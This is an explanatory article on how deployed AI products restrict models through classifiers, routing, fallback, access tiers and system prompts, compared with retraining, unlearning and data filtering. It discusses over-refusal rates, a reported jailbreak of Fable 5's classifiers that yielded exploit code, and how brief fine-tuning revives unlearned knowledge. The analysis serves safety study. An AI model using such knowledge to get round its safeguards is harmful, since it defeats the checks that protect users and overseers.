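# Telling product-layer AI safeguards apart from changes to the model

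## Where a safety measure can act in a deployed AI system

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as by helping with a cyberattack. To add one, developers can change the model, the trained program that produces the answers. They can also leave the model unchanged and put controls around it, such as a filter, a rule about who may use it, or a switch that sends risky questions elsewhere. A company that announces new safety measures for a chatbot may have done either or both, and users often cannot tell which.

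Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, illustrate the difference between a model and a system with OpenAI's products: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and other software. They similarly divide safeguards into those "baked into the model parameters" during development and external ones that monitor and control the system in use. A *model-level change* alters the model's weights or architecture, for example by retraining the model or replacing it with another. A *product-layer measure* works outside the model and leaves it unchanged.

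### Weights, tokens and sampling

A language model consists of weights and an architecture. The weights are a very large set of numbers, each giving the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. Training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs, and they then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The architecture is the plan for computing with the weights, and it specifies how many layers the network has and how information passes through them. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose attention mechanism identifies the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

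Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one (sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.

Inference settings can noticeably alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The best known is temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, for a borderline request, a model gives 60% to a token that opens a helpful answer and 40% to one that opens a refusal. At temperature 1, it refuses 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it refuses about 31% of the time (0.16 divided by 0.52), and close to zero the refusals disappear because the software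 always takes the likelier token. Another setting limits how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers. This limit affects quality, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to extra computation at the time of use.

### One request, from account to screen

Suppose a user pastes code into a chat app and asks for its security flaws and a program that exploits one of them. The request typically follows the path below, though some products order the steps differently or leave some out.

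The product looks up the account's plan, organisation and country, and perhaps whether the company has verified the holder. It can then apply a rule that blocks the user before any AI runs. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to block foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access at once, although the order did not change the models themselves.

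If a request passes, the software places a system prompt before the user's message. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the model processes with every conversation and the user normally does not see. Adding one sentence, such as an instruction not to write working exploits, can change the model's answers, and an engineer can delete that sentence as easily as any other text.

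A safety classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system, also examines the request. Many classifiers produce a risk score, which the product compares with a threshold. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the rule for a filter on answers as follows:

G(y) = y if S(y) ≤ τ, and nothing otherwise

Here y is the model's answer, S(y) is its risk score and τ is the threshold. The same rule works for requests. Lowering τ blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such filters, argue that every filter has this trade-off.

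When the classifier stops a request (a *block*), the developer has to decide what happens next. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, compared three designs. One returned a fixed refusal, another added a cautionary system prompt before the model answered, and the third rewrote harmful answers. The fixed refusal made responses safer but left noticeably more requests without a useful reply, and the other two did better overall. A product can also send the blocked request to another, usually less capable, model (*fallback*).

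Many products contain a router, a component that chooses which model answers each message. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT as a group of models, some weaker and cheaper than others, with a router in front. Many users took it for a single model. The *served model*, the one that produces the answer, can therefore change from one message to the next under the same product name. By editing the routing rule, an engineer can change which model answers a user without changing any model's weights.

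Once a request reaches the model, developers can still apply safeguards without retraining it. Besides setting the temperature, software can restrict which tokens the sampler may pick. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, describes tools that make answers follow a set pattern, limit them to predefined options or block whole topics. Developers can also monitor activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it produces each token. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends small classifiers trained on these numbers, on the grounds that they are often harder to bypass than filters that check only text. Software can also alter activations while the model runs, which changes its behaviour without changing the stored weights.

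An output classifier then checks the answer and can stop it. When the model uses tools, such as a web browser, there is more to check than one question and one answer. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety document for the model, which covers protections on user inputs, tool interactions and final outputs.

What the app displays is also a design decision. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic announced that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests flagged by the classifiers and that users would get a notice each time. Another app could show the same answer without a notice. The exchange may also be stored after the answer is displayed. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

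### Capability, disposition and availability

If the user in the example doesn't get an exploit, the model may lack the *capability* to write one. Capability is what a model can do when somebody prompts it competently and nothing stops it. Or the model may be able to write the exploit but tend to decline because of its training or instructions. That tendency is its *disposition*, and the resulting answer is a *model refusal*. Or it may be that the model would readily write the exploit, but a classifier or account rule kept it from this user. *Availability* is what a given user can obtain, and it can differ between two people who send the same prompt to the same weights.

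Users tend to confuse product-layer safeguards with changes to the model because the result on the screen is the same. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and acknowledges that users experience this as the model refusing.

Disposition and capability are just as easy to confuse. The 2023 essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* examined a test in which two dated versions of GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All 500 were prime, and the June version did much worse than the March version, so many readers concluded that the model had deteriorated. A rerun with 500 composite numbers showed that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually checked for divisors. The model's habit of guessing had changed, and the test gave no evidence that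 it had lost any mathematical ability.

The essay attributes a model's capability to pre-training, the long and expensive first phase of training, and its behaviour to the cheaper fine-tuning that follows. That division is now dated because capability gains increasingly come from the later phases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Knowing that a developer has fine-tuned a model is therefore not enough to determine whether it can do more or less than before.

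### Four situations in which the difference matters

Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads weights the developer has published, gets the model without its classifiers, router or account checks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use and modify published models beyond the original developer's control, and that many of these models now exist in versions fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. A change to the model itself is copied along with the weights, though it may not last. For example, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo unlearning, a kind of training that aims to remove particular knowledge. Removing harmful material from the data before pre-training appears to be more durable.

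The developer's staff may use the model through internal tools, sometimes before the public can, and the company decides which safeguards outside the model apply there. Outsiders know especially little about this kind of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A classifier on the public app does not cover internal use unless someone also installs it there. Retraining carries over more easily, but only if staff use the retrained version rather than an earlier copy.

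Some customers get fewer safeguards than others. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model sold in two forms. In this arrangement some customers can use the full capability, and who else gains access depends on how carefully the developer chooses those customers and how well they protect their logins. If the developer had removed the capability through training, a stolen login would be less useful, but security teams that wanted the capability for defence would not have it either.

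The outer layer can also fail while everything else stays in place. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code that showed how to exploit one. When a filter fails like this, what the user can get depends on the disposition training has given the model and on the model's capabilities. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon findings, so this bypass exposed little of what sets Fable 5 apart. That is reassuring about this technique but is weaker evidence about others. The new classifier was ready within three weeks of the government's order,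 which shows that a developer can replace an outer layer quickly and could withdraw one just as fast.

### The case for judging only the whole system

Ordinary users are affected only by how the whole system behaves, so if an app reliably declines to write exploits, it hardly matters to them which component is responsible. Safety engineers have traditionally focused on the whole system too. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts the practice of assessing a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather that a self-driving car will encounter, with work on frontier AI, which typically considers the model apart from any specific application.

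Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, except for content that is harmful in itself, such as child sexual abuse material. They give the example of a phishing email, which may be a normal email whose malicious part is the web page it links to. The model never sees that page, so to refuse all phishing it would have to refuse to write emails. Account rules fit this reasoning rather well, because a company can verify that someone who asks about exploits works on a hospital's security team, while the model cannot tell that from the request.

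*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects to their blanket claim and argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it. This position seems sounder, and part of their 2024 argument has since weakened. They treated information about pathogens as readily available online and laboratory work as the real obstacle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, several developers added safeguards to new models during 2025 because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Even a reader who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument has a reason to ask where a safeguard sits, because safeguards in the outer layers work only on routes that include those layers.

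### What an outside observer sees

Finding this out from outside is difficult. The developer announces a feature, say "improved cybersecurity protections", and the observer has only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. In the notation of Kuamr and colleagues, slightly simplified, the user receives

y′ = G(M(x))

where x is the request, M the model and G the filter between the model and the user. If y′ was an exploit last week and is a refusal today, a new M behind the old G would explain it, and so would the old M behind a new G.

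In a deployed product, several different changes could produce the same refusal. The developer may have trained the model to decline or added a sentence to the system prompt. It may have lowered a classifier's threshold and written the block message in the model's usual style. It may also have started routing security questions to a smaller model, or flagged the observer's account.

Specialists face the same difficulty. After the GPT-5 launch, Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, told Goldman that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he could not confirm it. William Falcon, who heads the company Lightning AI, said nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that GPT-4 had not used a router too. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes a similar problem for researchers studying GPT-4's changing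 behaviour, who had to rely on their own tests, extrapolation from other machine-learning tools and speculation.

Telling these explanations apart takes more than a single answer, because they differ in where else the refusal should appear. If the developer has retrained the model, the refusal should appear on every *surface* that offers the new version, whether the chat app, the developer's programming interface (API) or a cloud reseller. If the cause is a flag on one account, the same request from another account should still get an answer.

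## How classifiers, routing and access tiers limit a model from outside

### From written rules to a working classifier

A safety classifier begins as a written policy, because a developer must define what counts as dangerous before training a system to detect it. Anthropic has published the four-category policy behind Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
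|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, tools for evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis | Allow |

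"Dual use" means attackers and defenders both do this kind of work. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Since the text of a request may not show whether the user has that permission, developers also use *access tiers*, which give vetted customers fewer restrictions than the public.

The next step is to turn the policy into training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, the company collected exchanges that broke its cyber rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that worried it most. Over several rounds, it added further attempts generated by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many steps with tools, since these make large-scale abuse possible. Training adjusts the classifier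 until its scores match the labels on the examples, and leaves the main model's weights unchanged.

Fable 5.1 has two such detectors in sequence. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that smaller share, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. This saves money because the second language model doesn't have to run on every message. The probe is still a product-layer measure because it reads activations without altering them, but Anthropic would probably have to refit it for a new model.

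### The threshold and the safety margin

The developer still has to choose the score at which the classifier stops a request. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured how much this choice matters when the model behind the filter stays the same. They placed Jev, which returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement, in front of the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared results on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones from a test of excessive caution.

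On its own, the small model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts. When the filter, Jev, blocked everything with a score of 0.5 or more, that share fell to 2.4%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, and the filter accounted for 24 of the 27 refusals. Someone who saw only these results might well conclude that the model had been through heavy safety training. The 73.2% somewhat overstates the harm, since a keyword search treated every reply that did not look like a refusal as an answer. When one researcher checked 40 of these replies by hand, 34 were harmful.

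Two of the test prompts show why no threshold can prevent both refusals of harmless prompts and answers to harmful ones. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, while a question about how to snipe a local politician scored 0.47. Any threshold high enough to allow the harmless question also allows the harmful one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried to address this by checking the model's answer whenever the prompt had a middling score. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 4.0%, but the model now answered 5.6% of the harmful ones. The second check stopped 13 answers, six of which were safe.

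False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where harmless requests presumably far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful. A filter that catches all 10 and stops 1% of the others will block about 100 harmless requests, so about 10 of every 11 blocked requests will be harmless.

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls the *safety margin*. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent. It also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches only the probably harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. The developer can adjust the margin without changing the model, so a product may become stricter or more lenient from one week to the next while the model stays the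 same.

### Block, fallback or log

The developer also decides what the software does when the classifier fires, and can set it to block the exchange outright. Anthropic used this setting to test Fable 5 on offensive hacking tasks and reports that the system made no progress on them. The tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

With fallback, another model with its own training and safeguards handles the request. When a request goes from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, Opus may give a useful reply or decline. If Opus declines, the user sees a genuine model refusal, but from a model they did not select.

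The system can also let the answer through and keep a record. Logging does not change what the user sees, so outsiders cannot detect it from the answers. The developer can use the records later to restrict an account or retrain the classifier. Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 to cloud resellers as well as its own products. With Fable 5.1, it relaxed the rule for eligible business customers while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure.

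### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, are an unusually clear example of these measures because they have the same underlying weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with additional classifiers. It released Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for securing critical software.

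The launch announcement lists three areas in which Fable's new classifiers trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). The classifiers initially caught most biology and chemistry requests. The system card adds a fourth area, requests that could speed up the development of frontier AI models.

Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in the rest. That figure is an average over all users, so a biologist might encounter a fallback every day even if a novelist never did. Two months later, Anthropic confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology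 questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. An article on longform.social describes similar early observations in cybersecurity and suggests that the classifiers may have been detecting the topic rather than malicious intent. It relies on one person's initial tests, but its interpretation fits the wide margin that Anthropic describes.

A developer can lift restrictions for vetted users one area at a time. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards in place. Anthropic calls this version Fable 5 in one passage of the launch announcement and Mythos 5 in another. Both names fit because the weights are the same, but a customer can't learn much from either name about which safeguards apply.

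Press coverage can easily make a blocked ability look like a missing one. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) correctly reports that the new model "will be blocked from" cybersecurity tasks, but its headline suggests that the model cannot do them.

Fable's protection comes from its training as well as its classifiers. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and Fable and Mythos share that training because they share the same weights. The classifiers therefore account for the difference between the two products, but some refusals in either product may come from the model itself. Anthropic's statements do not give the share of refusals that each layer produces.

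### What changed between June and September 2026

The US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect on June 12, three days after the launch. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own app and developer platform on July 1 and was due to follow on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For a time, a person's access depended on their employer and on the company through which they bought it.

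Anthropic attributes Fable 5's stricter behaviour after its return to the cyber classifier it added in response to the reported bypass, and mentions no retraining of the main model. The classifier is enough to explain the change, so the simplest reading of the announcement is that the model itself did not change. But Anthropic does not say that the weights stayed the same, and a small adjustment to them at the same time would not contradict the announcement.

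On August 7 Anthropic loosened the restrictions. It had rewritten the biology classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now usually answer questions about lab results or symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design were still routed elsewhere.

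The fallback model for biology questions that triggered the classifier also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Claude Opus 5 by August. A toxicologist whose question triggered the classifier both at launch and in August could therefore have received a noticeably better answer in August, even though Fable wrote neither answer. The August announcement describes the new classifier in detail but does not mention the change of fallback model. As in July, it neither reports nor rules out a change to Fable's weights.

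Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. They are again two configurations with identical weights, but the model itself was new, and Anthropic released revised classifiers the same day. It now allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. It continued to redirect requests to write exploits, conduct penetration tests or search compiled programs. It regards searching compiled programs as more typical of attackers, because they often lack the source code. Flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests went to Opus 5.

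Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake), and elsewhere that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the improvement comes from allowing vulnerability searches, which would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate. The announcement also applies the 85% figure from August only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August post applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general.

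The system card for Fable 5.1 also reports a wider safety margin, because the new model is better at hacking. A wider margin should normally produce more false alarms, yet the card reports fewer than Fable 5 had at launch. This can happen if the policy now permits more or the classifier is better at telling permitted requests from prohibited ones. But a user who began getting answers to a security question could not tell from this whether the old model would have answered it under the new rules. The July and August updates are clearer evidence about the safeguards outside the model, since Anthropic announced no new version of Fable with either of them.

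Customers had reasons to push for looser safeguards. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In under three months, Anthropic tightened one classifier and loosened others. The changes in July and August did not require a new version of Fable.

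### The capability behind the safeguards

The capability behind the safeguards grew while public access was changing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and tries to develop a working exploit. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Opus 5 succeeded in 131.

Anthropic publishes no cyber results for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers fired consistently across these evaluations and routed the tasks to Opus 4.8, so the scores would have been nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. An outside tester who ran the same evaluation on Fable 5.1 would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. The result would show what an ordinary Fable user can get, but would greatly underestimate what Fable 5.1's weights can do.

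A similar effect appears in less sensitive work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents that was not designed to measure safeguards. Anthropic tested Fable with its normal safeguards on and believes that their interventions probably lowered its scores. Chance may account for some of the gap. A reader who didn't know about the shared weights could reasonably have taken Fable for a slightly weaker model.

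The claim that the weights are identical rests on Anthropic's word, but outside testing supports the narrower claim that the safeguards can be separated from the model. SC Media reports that two organisations, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, tested Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards attached. Because Anthropic can attach these safeguards to another model, they cannot consist only of changes to Fable's weights.

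The restrictions also vary by product and by customer. Claude Enterprise subscribers can use Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for human review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, so a company without direct access to Mythos can still use some of its cyber capability through this narrower tool. To hinder distillation, Anthropic stopped developers with API accounts created on or after September 1 from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping its earlier reasoning. Older accounts can still do this for now, so the same sequence of requests to the same model can produce different results depending on when the account was created.

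Even vetted customers get a model with some limits. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models. The capability tests ran with Mythos's safeguards off, but participants in Anthropic's life sciences programme get relaxed safeguards in their own field and the normal ones elsewhere. The name "Mythos" therefore covers several safeguard setups, and a result from one may not hold for another.

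### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a similar division between public and vetted users. It was the first model the company placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the initial release limits cyber work to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocks the creation of exploits.

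A small group of testers has fuller access. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which the company declined to name. OpenAI plans to extend access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for cyber defenders, once it is confident that the model has "the right calibration". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse.

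Astra resembles Fable and Mythos up to this point, but OpenAI also says it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Astra therefore combines changes to the model with safeguards outside it. If the testers use the same weights as the public, their model has the same refusal training, and OpenAI needs another way to make it more willing to help them, perhaps through its instructions. If they use a separately trained version, the tiers differ in the model itself. The public restrictions would look much the same either way.

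OpenAI's previous generation shows that both possibilities are realistic. In August 2026 it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes as a more permissive version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared this version with GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue access and treated them as two models. On ExploitBench, a test of turning vulnerabilities into working exploits, Sol had the top score when attempts were limited to 300 turns, and its lead narrowed at 600. The separate names and scores show that OpenAI was offering a specialised version alongside wider access to a general one, but they do not prove that the weights differ.

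The description of an access programme may also leave unclear whether the model itself has changed. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers selected institutions "a less restricted version of our services", after checks that include their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI could make a service less restricted by turning off a classifier, changing the system prompt or supplying a model with different training. A researcher in the programme would see more questions answered, but would need further evidence to tell which change OpenAI had made.

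## How training changes what a model will do or can do

Some changes to a model remove a capability, while others only make the model less likely to use it. A short round of extra training can teach a model to decline certain requests, but a developer who wants a model that never learned the facts needed to answer them usually has to train one from scratch.

### Refusal training and safe completions

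After pre-training, a language model will try to continue almost any text, including a request for malware. In refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, writes a suitable refusal for each, and adjusts the weights to make those refusals more probable. For each example, the training software tries to reduce the quantity

L = −log p(r | x)

where x is the request, r is the desired refusal and p(r | x) is the probability the model gives to r after reading x. If that probability rises from 0.4 to 0.99, L falls from 0.92 to 0.01. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which human raters or other AI systems score the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. They include harmless requests too, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

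This takes little compute compared with pre-training, and it mostly changes the model's disposition. L depends only on what the model writes, so training can reduce it by teaching the model to recognise and decline harmful requests, without removing any of its knowledge of malware. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around them, and a little further training on a relevant task revives them.

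Developers can check what a model is able to do without its safeguards because they keep versions that lack them. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, which has no safeguards, to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short. The finished model refused the tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown whether it was capable of them.

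Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the content of the model's answer rather than teaching the model which requests to answer and which to decline. It rewards useful answers and penalizes harmful detail. If a user asks which cleaning products react dangerously, the model might explain what to keep apart but leave out how to produce a gas deliberately. The model still has the knowledge it left out. An outsider may find this omission harder to spot than a refusal, since a deliberately general answer can seem to come from a model that knows less.

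The main drawback of both methods is misplaced caution, which further training can reduce. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, reports that in Anthropic's tests Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of harmless requests and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 0.28%. In about 700 test exchanges, Opus 4.7 also accepted users' stated purposes more readily. It engaged with some educational questions about hate and discrimination that Opus 4.6 had refused outright. If a model starts answering a user's requests after an update, it may therefore have become more willing to answer rather than more capable.

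### OpenAI's update of October 3, 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail one change in what a model will do. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote guides to good and bad responses with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI counted a response as undesired if it didn't fully comply with the guides. It estimates that undesired responses then fell by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health, including psychosis and mania, by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

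OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of the model. The safety rows below give the share of answers that did not break the relevant OpenAI policy, as judged by another AI model. The last row gives the share of short factual questions that the model answered correctly.

| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
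| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 46% | 44% |

In the mental health test, the share of unacceptable answers fell by about 90%, more than the 65% drop that OpenAI estimates for real conversations. OpenAI built its tests around hard cases that its existing models handled badly. A test made from one model's failures tends to overstate the next model's improvement, because even random differences between the two will turn some of those failures into successes. The estimate from real traffic does not have this problem, but it depends on finding very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

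The clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses also found 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. That comparison covers more than the October update. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of the responses.

OpenAI's blog post is good evidence that the update changed the model's weights. It lists "we post-train the model and update product interventions" as a step in the company's general process, and says of this update that OpenAI "taught the model" to recognise distress. Post-training, the training that follows pre-training, changes the weights. The addendum does not mention training, but its results are consistent with it. Scores rose in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content, including several unrelated to distress. A filter for mental health conversations would not explain the gains in those unrelated categories, though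 a revised system prompt might.

The documents give much less support for crediting the whole 65 to 80% fall to the new weights. OpenAI attributes the fall for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The company had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models. It made that switch message by message, according to a statement Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI does not report how much each measure contributed.

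The update seems to have left the model's general knowledge about the same. Its accuracy on SimpleQA fell by two percentage points, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. With about 4,000 questions, these differences could be slight real losses, but they are much smaller than the changes in how the model responded to distress. SimpleQA tests only factual recall, so other abilities could have changed without affecting the score.

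### Unlearning

For unlearning, researchers assemble a "forget" set of documents on the unwanted topic and a "retain" set of ordinary text, then train the model to treat the two differently. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested a leading method of this kind called circuit breaking. It trains small adapters in several layers of the network with two goals, which one can write in simplified form as

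L = a · ‖h′(u) − h(u)‖ + b · max(0, cos(h′(v), h(v)))

Here h is the original model's activations, h′ is the altered model's, u is text from the retain set, v is text from the forget set, and a and b set the balance between the goals. The first term is small when the model processes retain-set text as it did before. The cosine in the second term measures how similar the old and new activations are for forget-set text, and it is zero when they are at right angles. The training should therefore disrupt how the model processes text about dangerous virology, for example, while it still handles text about cooking normally.

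This method needs no new pre-training, and in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues it had only a minor effect on general abilities. Other methods have done more damage. The team did not test one of them, TAR, because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities.

Circuit breaking also looked successful on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The altered models scored lower than models that had never seen most of the relevant text. On this test alone, circuit breaking would appear to remove the capability more thoroughly than leaving the material out of training.

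### Measuring how fast a capability returns

Researchers who have the model's weights can test further whether the knowledge is still there. They fine-tune the altered model briefly on related text and test it at intervals to see how quickly its scores recover. Since any model can learn something from new text, they need to compare it with a model that never had the knowledge. If the altered model improves much faster, the knowledge was probably still in its weights in some form. If it improves just as slowly, that suggests it is learning the subject from scratch.

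Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance to further training in training steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of text. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which further training consistently undid existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and often fewer. They tested their own models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. The models trained on filtered data resisted for more than ten times as long as those with circuit breaking.

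A second experiment gives even clearer evidence about unlearning. The team fine-tuned the same models on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to the forbidden biology. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their ability to answer the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the articles did not teach the subject, the most plausible explanation is that the circuit-breaking models had kept the knowledge and fine-tuning disturbed whatever was suppressing it. A company could therefore weaken this safeguard by accident when it adapts an open model to its own documents.

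Fast recovery is strong evidence that a capability survived, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that it is gone, because different text or another training method might have restored it sooner. The test also requires changing the model, which outsiders can do with open models. For a closed model such as Claude, they would normally need the developer to run the test or give them special access.

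### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to remove unwanted biology before pre-training. A keyword search first flagged documents containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list that another AI model had drawn from specialist papers. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and passed without further examination. A small text classifier then separated the flagged documents that were about the unwanted topic from those that only used some of the same words.

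The team trained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained the baseline model on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. This removed some harmless biology, which the team accepted in order to miss fewer dangerous documents.

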